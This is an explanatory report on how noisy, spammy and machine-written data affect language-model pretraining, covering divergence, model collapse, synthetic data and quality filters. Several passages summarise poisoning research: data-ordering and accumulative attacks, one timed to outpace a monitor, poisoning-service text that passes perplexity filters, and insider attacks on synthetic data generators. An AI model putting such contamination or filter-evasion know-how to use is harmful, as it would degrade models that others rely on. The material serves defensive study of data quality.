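Ru and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 8 billion tokens of web text plus noise. They drew the noise from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and made about 100 of those tokens more common, because real gibberish also contains some tokens more often than others. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. In a model with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 training steps.

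The long training runs probably reduced the damage from noise. Each of the smaller models trained on about 197 billion tokens, which is 20 to 25 passes over the dataset. By then a model gains little from more text, so training on noise a fifth of the time does it little harm.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Revisited* that noise harms shorter training runs more. They trained a small eight-layer model after replacing half the tokens in 10% to 50% of the documents with random ones. The table shows how much the loss on clean text rose.

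| Training tokens | 5% of tokens random | 25% of tokens random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 2.4% |

### Why a model can learn noise separately

Ru and colleagues explain that the effect is small because noise and text don't overlap. A long string of random tokens almost never occurs in real writing, so the preceding tokens show whether text or noise comes next. In principle, one model can therefore make the same predictions after ordinary text as a model trained on clean data, and give every token roughly the same probability after gibberish.

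In practice a model has limited capacity, so fitting the noise better may mean fitting the text slightly worse. Let p_c be the typical probability that a clean model gives to the correct next token in text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that each gain in p_n costs k times as much in p_c. The trade lowers the average training loss only if the noise share a is above

k × p_n / (p_c + k × p_n)

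Below that share, the noise doesn't change which model is best. With a loss of 2.9 on text and 10.8 on noise, k would have to be at least about 145 for the threshold to reach 5%. Ru and colleagues found that k was much greater than one for random noise, which is so hard to predict that a model can barely improve at it.

The formula also implies that more predictable noise should do less harm. To check this, the team trained a model on data containing 5% noise, drawn mostly from about 2,000 neighbouring vocabulary entries. Its loss on clean text was lower than with noise drawn from the whole vocabulary.

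The argument has two limits. It describes the best possible model, and Ru and colleagues say they did not analyse how training reaches it. It also applies best when noise and text are in separate documents. If random tokens are scattered through a document, the model has to predict the real words from a damaged context.

### The cost in compute

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) give figures that separate the two kinds of harm, displacement and interference. They replaced whole sequences with random tokens and trained 160-million-parameter models for 10,000 or 20,000 steps.

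A run of 20,000 steps with 50% noise includes as much clean text as a clean run of 10,000 steps. The noisy run finished with a loss of 3.656 and the shorter clean run with 3.627, while a clean run of 20,000 steps reached 3.506. Noise therefore raised the loss by 0.150, of which 0.121 came from having half as much clean text and only 0.029 from the noise interfering with training.

Interpolating between the two clean runs gives a rough estimate of the compute wasted at each noise share:

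| Noise share | Rise in loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | about 12% |
| 30% | 0.076 | about 35% |
| 50% | 0.150 | about 58% |

Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeated documents, at the same 10% share, wasted up to 26% of the compute in a model of similar size, about twice as much as random noise did.

Noise inside documents seems to cost more per token. Subramanyam and colleagues fitted the formula

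loss = B / (D^0.396 × Q^0.401) + E

where D is the number of training tokens, Q is the share of undamaged documents, and B and E are constants. They take the small exponent on Q as a sign that models tolerate noise well. But the exponent on D is almost the same, so by this formula damaging half the documents is as bad as removing them, even though half the tokens in each damaged document are still genuine.

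### Mixed effects on tasks

Average loss can change only slightly while a particular ability changes more. Ru and colleagues tested their models on four text classification tasks by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. But average accuracy stayed between 71.1% and 71.3% whether the noise share was 0%, 1%, 5% or 20%. Some models trained with noise even had a lower loss than the clean one on text from arXiv and Wikipedia.

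The model trained with noise concentrated on fewer tokens had the lower loss on clean text, yet its accuracy with the simple classifier fell to 69.8%. More than half of the drop came from one test of sentiment in film reviews, and the drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier. The team proposed a change to how the classifier learns, but it helped the clean model about as much as it helped most of the noisy ones, so it is hardly a specific fix for noise.

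Guo and colleagues found a clearer effect on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must use the broader context of a passage to predict its last word. It is scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In models with a billion parameters, perplexity rose from 114 without noise to 130 with 5% noise and 160 with 15%. Accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%. These models had trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so they were weak to begin with, and a fully trained model might lose less.

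### When noise makes training diverge

Training can also fail completely. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on clean text mixed with random tokens. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They ran each setting 20 times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and other random choices. No run diverged on clean data.

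The kind of noise mattered a great deal. The team set noise at 55% of the tokens and drew it from sets ranging from five distinct tokens to the full vocabulary of 200,000. Smaller sets caused more divergence. Which five tokens made up the smallest set made little difference, even when some were among the most common in the data and others never appeared in it. Inserting noise between the real tokens was worse than overwriting some of them.

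The team didn't establish why a small set of tokens is worse. One untested explanation builds on Guo and colleagues' finding that models trained on noise increasingly use noisy tokens to predict other noisy tokens. This pattern would be easy to learn when the same five tokens keep recurring, and the model might strengthen it until training became unstable.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the size of the model, using the most harmful kind of noise, which inserts tokens drawn from a set of five. Depth (the number of layers) mattered much more than width (the length of the vectors that pass between layers). With only 5% noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, diverged about as often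 as ordinary ones.

### Telling noise from a high learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and training often diverges if the rate is too high. Zhang and colleagues found that developers can distinguish this failure from one caused by noise by using a number they can record during training.

The number comes from attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The model computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can draw on, and then calculates an attention logit for each pair:

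attention logit = (q · k) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that are proportional to e raised to each logit and add up to one. If one logit is 10 higher than another, its weight is about 22,000 times as large. Very large logits can therefore put almost all the weight on a single token, which makes training unstable.

The team recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, just as the earliest runs began to diverge. With noisy data, some runs diverged once this maximum passed about 1,800. With clean data and a high learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000. Even when noise made every run diverge, the maximum stayed below 4,000. If a run diverges with a maximum between 1,800 and 4,000, noise is therefore the more likely cause, and above 4,000 the learning rate is. Both thresholds held at every model size where the team tested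 them, including a mixture-of-experts model.

The thresholds apply to a setting as a whole. An individual run can pass 1,800 and stay stable, so the number is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. The threshold also depends on when in training developers measure it. The earlier study that proposed a threshold for high learning rates put it at 10,000 at step 2,000. Developers would have to repeat the calibration for their own training schedule.

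Other faults can complicate the diagnosis. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that hardware errors can make the largest attention logit jump, when it normally changes smoothly. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traces some late divergences to rounding errors that occur when the model's final scores for the next token grow too large, which the attention thresholds weren't designed to detect.

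### Clean data and QK-layernorm

Zhang and colleagues found that the attention logits grew because the query and key vectors became longer. QK-layernorm, an existing method for stabilising training, prevents this by rescaling the vectors before the model multiplies them. The vectors in these models have 128 components, so rescaling alone limits the logit to √128, or about 11, although trainable scaling factors can raise that limit.

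QK-layernorm prevented every divergence in the team's tests, even with 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. But it only keeps training stable and can't replace the text that noise displaced. Among runs that didn't diverge, loss on the real tokens was lowest with clean data and always rose with more noise.

Guo and colleagues tried a different remedy, training the model briefly on artificial sequences before the main run. With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model then reached its usual final loss on about half as much text. But the treatment also helped models trained on clean data. In the smaller models, the gain at 50% noise fell from 0.057 to 0.031 when the main run was twice as long, so it might be much smaller in a full-scale run.

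### Why the two studies differ

Ru and colleagues saw no divergence with up to 20% noise, while Zhang and colleagues saw some with 5%. Their experiments had little in common beyond the use of random tokens:

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million and 774 million | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Distinct noise tokens | about 50,000 | five in most tests |
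| Position of noise | after the clean text | inside documents |
| Noise share | 1% to 20% | 5% to 70% |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0185, before scaling |
| Main measure | loss on clean text | share of runs that diverge |

The training code that Ru and colleagues adapted draws sequences from random places in the data, so most sequences were either all text or all noise, which is the case their theory handles best. They also trained only one model per setting. If 15% of noisy runs diverged, all four runs in a set of four would still be stable about half the time.

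The gap in learning rates is smaller than it looks because Zhang and colleagues set theirs for a narrow reference model and used a scaling method that normally lowers the rate for most parameters as models get wider. For their models of width 1,024, the working rate would be about 0.0046, still nearly eight times the rate in the other study. They also used very little weight decay, and more of it might have slowed the growth of the query and key vectors. The clean runs were stable, so the high rate didn't cause divergence by itself, but it probably made the models less tolerant of noise. The team used the same rate in all the noise runs, so the experiments don't show how much a lower one would help.

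### How close this is to real training

Real web pages contain the kind of noise that Zhang and colleagues studied. Software changelogs, for example, are full of hash codes made from a small set of letters and digits. But noise drawn from just five tokens and spread through every document is extreme, as are the shares above 30% that the team needed to make its smaller models diverge.

An outsider would struggle to contaminate training data this way. Even 5% of a training mix is far more than planted comments could supply, and an attacker who owned enough pages still couldn't insert noise into other people's documents. An insider could, and a bug in the ingestion pipeline might too.

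The experiments may also understate the risk. The runs covered only about 5 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of Olmo 3's mix, so they couldn't reveal failures that take longer to develop. Deeper models diverged more often, and the largest models in use are much deeper than 35 layers. Nobody has published a test of whether a small share of noise, such as 0.1%, can destabilise a very large model over a full training run.

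### Bursts of noise

All these experiments spread noise through the training data. The same noise could do more harm if it arrived in a burst, within a few batches. A batch is the group of sequences that a model processes before each update to its parameters. Ru and colleagues used 640 sequences per batch and trained for 300,000 steps. With 1% noise, an average batch contains about six noisy sequences, and a batch with more than 4% noise would be unlikely to occur even once during training. If all the noise came together, it would fill 3,000 batches in a row.

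The main reason to worry about bursts is Adam, the optimiser used for most language models. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared gradient and uses it to scale the updates:

v_new = β₂ × v_old + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

update = learning rate × m / √v_new

Here m is a faster-moving average of the gradient itself. When gradients suddenly grow, v lags behind m, so the updates become too large. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) traced loss spikes to this lag and found that lowering β₂ removed them.

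If a parameter's gradient jumps from almost zero to a constant value and stays there, Adam's updates with β₂ = 0.999 peak after 12 steps at about 6.6 times their normal size. With β₂ = 0.95, the value that both Ru and Zhang used, they peak at only 1.1 times. Many developers also cap the total size of the gradient, which limits the damage further. This is an inference from how Adam works, and none of the noise studies tested a burst.

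When a loss spike follows a burst of noisy data, the data may not be the cause. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes how the optimiser can produce spikes by itself. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports a case in which developers later trained on the suspect data again and the spike did not recur.

If a burst of noise doesn't make training diverge, much of its effect may fade. The closest evidence comes from *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), which studied models that had seen translation test questions during training. An early burst of these questions inflated one model's score by about 70 points, but only about 40 points of that gain remained after another 100,000 steps. Later bursts left a larger effect, and spreading the questions evenly through training left the largest. The comparison is loose because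 test questions, unlike random noise, contain something to memorise, but it suggests an early burst of noise would do lasting harm mainly by making training diverge.

Timing can matter in deliberate attacks, but the studies that show this didn't use random noise. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) disrupted training just by changing the order of the batches, which requires control over how the developer feeds data to the model. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) studied models that keep learning from a live stream. The attack first used specially crafted data to make a model more sensitive, then severely damaged it in a single update, before a monitor could react.

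Training on a live stream is more exposed to bursts of noise than training on a fixed dataset, because the developer can't shuffle today's data with next month's. Holding new data in a buffer and mixing it with older text would spread out a burst, and capping each source's share of a batch would dilute it further. Developers who train on a fixed dataset get most of this protection by shuffling it before they start.

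## How much does spam and machine-written text harm a model?

Machine-written text can help or harm a model, depending mostly on who selects it. In one large study, models trained on a mix of one-third machine-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones learned five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. In another study, further training on short, popular social media posts cut a model's score on science questions from 72 to 57. About a quarter of crawlable web pages now contain text that AI wrote or edited, but neither study used those pages, so their effect on a large model remains uncertain.

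### Spam, machine-written pages and synthetic data

Discussions of "AI slop" often confuse commercial spam, machine-written web pages and synthetic training data. Commercial spam is text published to sell a product or climb the search rankings, such as adverts, keyword lists and gambling pages. It is older than language models, and people wrote much of it by hand. Machine-written web pages are pages that site owners publish with a chatbot's help, from a plumber's home page to a fake news site. Synthetic training data is text that a developer generates for training, such as the rewritten maths pages in *Olmo 3*.

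Synthetic data can help a model because the developer chooses the source material, checks the output and decides how much to use. For example, rewriting a messy but informative page keeps the information and makes it easier to learn. Nobody selects and checks spam or machine-written web pages in this way as they are produced. Spam contains little information and repeats it often. A machine-written page may read well, but it can contain errors that its publisher never noticed, and the developer doesn't choose how many such pages a crawl collects.

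The FineWeb team's experiment with a 2013 crawl is the closest thing to a direct test of commercial spam. The text with more adverts and keyword lists produced the worse model, but the two sets of text also differed in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from spam.

### How copying loses rare cases

The best-known worry about machine-written text is model collapse, the decline in quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model output. It can happen even if every document is accurate and well written.

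Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents includes one about a rare disease. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. Each new document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the disease, so the chance that none of them is comes to

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the next model's training data contains nothing about the disease, so the model can't write about it and the topic is lost permanently. If the topic survives, it runs a similar risk of disappearing in every later generation. The table gives the approximate chance that a topic has disappeared.

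| Documents on the topic at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

When models train on machine-written text, rare topics disappear quickly, while common ones last a long time. Real models also add errors because they may be too small to represent the data or training may not find the best fit.

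### The original experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in a real language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue every passage in the training set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process.

When none of the original articles were kept, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28, equivalent to an 11% rise in loss, from about 3.0 to 3.3. When a random 10% of the original articles were mixed in at each generation, performance fell only slightly. The writing also became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

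The models often repeated phrases, so the team tested whether repetition was the cause of the degradation by penalising it during generation. The penalty made later models worse, doubling their perplexity.

### What changes when developers keep the real data

In the experiment's harshest setting, each generation's output replaces all earlier text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested adding new machine-written text to the earlier text instead. They trained sequences of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to the originals.

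In the rare-disease example, the original document now stays in the collection, so the topic can't vanish. Its share can still shrink from 1 in 1,000 to as little as 1 in 11,000 after ten new batches.

The team also proved a version of the result for linear regression. If all the data accumulates, the newest batch at generation i is 1/i of the total, so it contributes only 1/i² to the squared error. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's.

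| Training data for each new model | After 10 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | 10 | grows steadily |
| Only the newest synthetic data, in growing amounts | about 2.9 | grows slowly |
| All real and synthetic data so far | at most about 1.55 | at most about 1.64 |

Keeping the earlier data stops the decline, whereas adding more synthetic data only slows it. The evidence from language models is limited, though, because the models were tiny and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a similar test with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when the earlier data was kept.

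### Can a small synthetic share limit progress?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, replied that a model can stop improving even if it never gets worse. Their simplest result, also for linear regression, is

test error ≈ σ² × d / n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the random noise in the data, d is the number of features, n is the number of examples and p is the synthetic share. The last term, c², measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data differs from the real one. The first part of the error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second part doesn't, so adding data can't bring the total error below it.

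The team concludes that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse. That is correct, but the error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is very low. The table sets σ² and c² to 1 and shows how much data it takes for the floor to make up half the error.

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 400 |
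| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 16 |

This formula conflicts with the scaling law that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted to data with random tokens, in which a developer can always make up for damaged documents by adding more data. This is probably because the two describe different kinds of error. Random errors differ from one another and average out, whereas a model learns a consistent error as if it were true. If so, pages that share a mistake are a more lasting problem than the same number of pages of gibberish.

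The evidence from language models is weaker than the mathematics. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on a mix of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the model's improvement. The team expected a plateau but did not observe one. They also trained models of different depths on synthetic stories alone. Beyond about 30 billion tokens, the deeper models did worse than the shallower ones.

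### Where the dispute stands

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. In one case, two teams looked at the same graph of an image model's error, which doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said the model had avoided it because the error had stopped rising.

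Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers keep their old data and existing web content remains available after a model is trained. In the simple copying process above, the expected number of generations until only one kind of document remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. For a dataset the size of the web, that would mean trillions of models. They expect rare material to disappear and think the way performance scales may change, though they can't say by how much.

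Work from 2026 has not settled how synthetic data affects scaling. *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that carefully accumulating data can prevent a catastrophe, but that synthetic data still causes problems for scaling. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that the formal analyses assume a single chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before. On the web, thousands of models train on shared data and add to it.

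The assumption that machine-written text replaces human text may still be realistic for small, closed collections. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studies medical records, where a hospital's models could learn mostly from reports that earlier models wrote. The researchers passed synthetic reports through five generations of models, first with GPT-2 and then with the much larger Qwen3-8B.

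### Mixing synthetic and real text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of synthetic training data in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on up to 200 billion tokens of web text mixed with text written by a 7-billion-parameter model. The synthetic text was either rephrased web pages or new "textbooks" that the model wrote from outlines.

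| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rephrased pages | same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long runs |
| Rephrased pages only | no faster |
| One-third textbooks | better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks | worse |
| Textbooks only | much worse |

The best share of rephrased pages was about 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller experiments. The difference fits the idea that rephrasing keeps the variety of the original pages, while a model writing from an outline has to supply the content itself. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better for training than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from the 8-billion one.

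These results contradict the strongest reading of Dohmatob's theory. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to unlimited data and model size, the predicted loss was lower for every mixture of synthetic and web text than for web text alone. The theory assumes that the real data matches the test data exactly, so synthetic data can only add error, but real web text is far from ideal, and a good rewrite can improve on it.

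However, the comparison makes synthetic data look better than it is, because the web text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which filters also do. The study also covered only one generation of training. Still, its results suggest that an attacker would do little damage by adding a moderate share of fluent but mediocre text. In long runs, even the textbooks became harmful only when their share of the data passed a point somewhere between one-third and two-thirds.

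### Training on low-quality social media posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested human-written text with little substance. They continued training existing chat models on posts from Twitter (now X). In one version, junk meant posts under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the comparison set was posts over 100 tokens with none. In the other, junk meant posts that GPT-4o-mini identified as having shallow topics or clickbait wording.

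The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B on hard school science questions and on a test of finding information in long texts. Before this training, the model scored 77.2 on the first and 93.9 on the second.

| Junk share | Science, short popular posts | Long texts, short popular posts | Science, shallow posts | Long texts, shallow posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
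| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts had almost no effect when they made up a fifth of the data, and shallow posts did no clear harm until they made up more than 80%. Much of the damage came from the model answering without any reasoning, which it did in 84% of its wrong answers after training on short, popular posts. Training on short posts could easily cause this, but length wasn't the whole explanation. When the team selected posts by popularity alone, the model's science score was still 16.6 points lower after training on popular posts than on unpopular ones.

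The harm was also hard to undo. Even after the researchers trained the model on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which held nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, its science score remained 17.3 points below the original.

These experiments used about 1.2 million tokens of posts, or a five-millionth of Olmo 3's mix. That was enough to do harm because the posts came at the end of training and nothing else diluted them. The result is therefore a warning for developers who update a finished model on a live feed, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of the same posts scattered through trillions of other tokens.

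### How much of the web is machine-written?

The best current estimate is that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases going back to 2019 and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share was rising by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

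No detector is reliable enough to give such a figure directly. The team's main detector, the open version of Pangram, catches about 72% of AI text in a standard English test. To measure how often it wrongly flags human writing, the researchers ran it on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

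If a detector flags a fraction F of pages, catches a fraction s of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, the true share is

(F − f) / (s − f)

If a detector with s = 72% and f = 4.5% flags 27% of pages, the true share is about 33%. Visokay and colleagues report a range of 22.9% to 24.4%, using a more elaborate version of this correction with a second detector for English and different error rates for different kinds of page.

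The real figure could well be higher. The two detectors tend to miss the same AI pages, which biases the estimate downwards. The main detector also caught only 36% of AI text in a test of other languages, where the text came from models of around 2023. But a page counts as AI even if AI only edited it, so the share of words that AI wrote may be lower than 24%.

Machine-written text is unevenly spread:

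| Group of pages | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Best-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

A crawler that favours well-linked sites will therefore collect less of it, though still a considerable amount.

The share of pages containing AI text must be higher among new pages than the 24% for the whole web, because the overall share is rising. If a third of crawled pages were new each year and the rest stayed the same, about 40% of the new ones would have to contain AI text to produce the recent growth. If only a fifth were new, about 56% would. A 2025 study by Ahrefs, a search marketing company, found AI text in 74% of 900,000 new pages, according to its title in the reference list of *DeGenTWeb* (2026). These estimates for new pages are much less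 certain than the 24% figure.

Even 1% of a crawl is more than 20 million pages, so ordinary publishers have already put far more machine-written text online than an attacker is likely to.

### Spam in GPT-4o's tokeniser

Developers of closed models rarely reveal how much spam they train on, but a model's tokeniser can provide a clue. A typical tokeniser starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair until it reaches the developer's chosen number of tokens. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it appears very often in the text used to build the tokeniser.

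OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new tokeniser of about 200,000 tokens. Within days Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the tokeniser's 100 longest Chinese tokens. Nearly all were phrases from pornography and gambling spam. OpenAI has not explained how they got there, but the likely cause is that spam sites repeat the same phrases across huge numbers of pages and nobody had cleaned the Chinese text well enough.

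Tokens that come from spam waste space in the vocabulary. They can also cause odd behaviour if the developer later filters the spam out of the training data, because the model then barely learns what those tokens mean.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) classified more than 23% of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT's vocabulary as pornography or gambling. A tokeniser generally merges more frequent phrases earlier, so the researchers used the order of the tokens to estimate that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's training data. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built the tokeniser from text similar to the training data, which outsiders can't check. The tokens are good evidence that spam got into the pipeline, but they don't show that it made GPT-4o worse.

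### Attacks on synthetic data generators

An attacker could also target the system that produces synthetic data. *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare direct test of an attack meant to lower quality in general. It covers tables of personal records, which organisations sometimes replace with synthetic versions to protect privacy. The attacker is an insider, either at the organisation that owns the records or at the company it hires to generate the synthetic ones.

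In one attack, an insider reverses some of the yes-or-no labels in the real data, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers trained generators on the altered tables, trained classifiers on the generators' output, and tested the classifiers on real records. A small neural network's accuracy fell by only 2.9% with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.3% with 30% reversed. It fell by 44% with 50% reversed, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

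Among the other attacks, training the generator on unrelated data reduced the neural network's accuracy by 56%, while stopping the generator's training early reduced it by only 1.6%. Adding noise to the finished tables reduced a simpler classifier's accuracy by 41% but the neural network's by only 2%. The recipient can't compare the synthetic records with the private originals, so Liu and colleagues recommend tracking where the data came from and auditing the generator's settings. These percentages apply to small tables and don't carry over to text.

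Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that ordinary poisoning rarely spreads through synthetic text. They poisoned a model on particular topics and then had it answer a broad set of questions. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained the planted material, mainly because very few questions touched on those topics. This limit wouldn't apply to a generator whose overall quality had dropped, since its answers could be worse on every topic. Developers should therefore test a generator's output in a small proxy run before using it at scale.

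## How do quality filters separate junk from usable text, and where do they fail?

Quality filters remove most crude junk, and models trained on filtered text clearly outperform models trained on raw web pages. But the filters measure surface features, such as a page's language, layout and resemblance to text that developers already like. Standard filters don't check whether a page is true or whether its code works. Fluent junk can therefore pass, and the filters also throw out genuine manuals and equations.

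### Addresses and languages

The filter that takes the least compute checks only a page's address. Developers keep lists of hosts known for spam or pornography and drop every page from those hosts. In CuraWeb, Li and colleagues removed 5.5% of the documents this way after exact deduplication.

Some blocklists rely on statistics instead of known names. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* blocked a host if more than 0.1% of its pages named a dating site, or if more than 0.5% contained a banned expression. The paper accepts that this would block many harmless sites in order to keep harmful text out.

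Next, a language detector estimates the probability that a page is in the language the developer wants, and the pipeline drops pages below a cut-off. This removes many pages, since only 28.1% of the raw crawl in *Anti-AI in the Wild* was English. CuraWeb's cut-off is 0.5. According to Graf and colleagues, Olmo 3's is 0.65, and its pipeline applies the heuristic filters before the language detector. Detectors respond to familiar words even when the sentences make no sense, which is how a page of tarpit nonsense could pass FineWeb's detector.

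### Length, symbols and repetition

Most heuristic filters descend from the rules that DeepMind wrote for Gopher, its 2021 language model. These are the main ones:

| Feature of the document | Gopher's rules drop it if |
|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 words |
| Hash signs or ellipses | there are more than 0.1 per word |
| Words containing a letter | they are under 80% of all words |
| Common English words | it has fewer than two from a list of eight |
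| Lines starting with a bullet point | they are over 90% of all lines |
| Most common phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | it fills over 20%, 18% or 16% of the characters |
| All repeated phrases of 5 words | they fill over 15% of the characters |
| All repeated phrases of 10 words | they fill over 10% of the characters |

The eight common words are "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Another pipeline, C4's, drops lines that don't end in a punctuation mark. It also drops whole pages that contain a curly bracket, because such brackets are usually stray program code.

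Here is a made-up piece of spam:

> Cheap watches! Buy cheap watches online. Best cheap watches 2026 #watches #sale #cheap. Cheap watches from $9, cheap watches shipped free, cheap watches for men. Order cheap watches today #deal.

And here is an ordinary passage of similar length:

> The river floods most winters, so the village keeps its boats on high ground until the water falls. When the water has gone, the farmers clear the ditches and mend the broken fences.

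The table applies five of the rules, ignoring capitals and punctuation when matching phrases.

| Rule | Limit | Spam | Ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | at least 50 | 30 | 35 |
| Hash signs per word | at most 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Words containing a letter | at least 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Words from the list of eight | at least 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Characters in the most common word pair | at most 20% | 47% | 9% |

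The spam repeats "cheap watches" seven times, which takes up 91 of its 194 characters, or 47%. The spam fails every rule except the one on letters. The ordinary passage fails only the length rule, because it is an excerpt.

CuraWeb's limits are much looser. Li and colleagues accept anything over 25 words, allow up to 0.38 symbols per word, and dropped the common-word rule. The spam would pass these checks, so a repetition limit or a later filter would have to stop it.

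### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a small language model over each document and drops those the model predicts badly. It catches gibberish easily, because ordinary text might have a perplexity of about 20, while tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a perplexity of about 50,000.

Perplexity filtering is much less useful against text that reads well. A sentence repeated a hundred times is very easy to predict, so the filter has to be combined with repetition rules. Deliberately false text can also be predictable. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found a median perplexity of 31 for text from a poisoning service, compared with 42 for real pages from FineWeb.

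### Quality classifiers

*DataComp-LM* gives a detailed example of the last step, the classifier used to build the DCLM training set. It is a fastText model, which scores a document from its words and word pairs. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, taken from a collection of instructions and answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages that had already passed heuristic filters.

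The score has a simple meaning if the classifier is ideal, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain:

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good is how likely document x is among the positive examples, and p_web is how likely it is among ordinary pages. A document three times as likely among the positive examples as among ordinary pages scores 0.75. The developer then ranks all documents by score and keeps a fixed share from the top.

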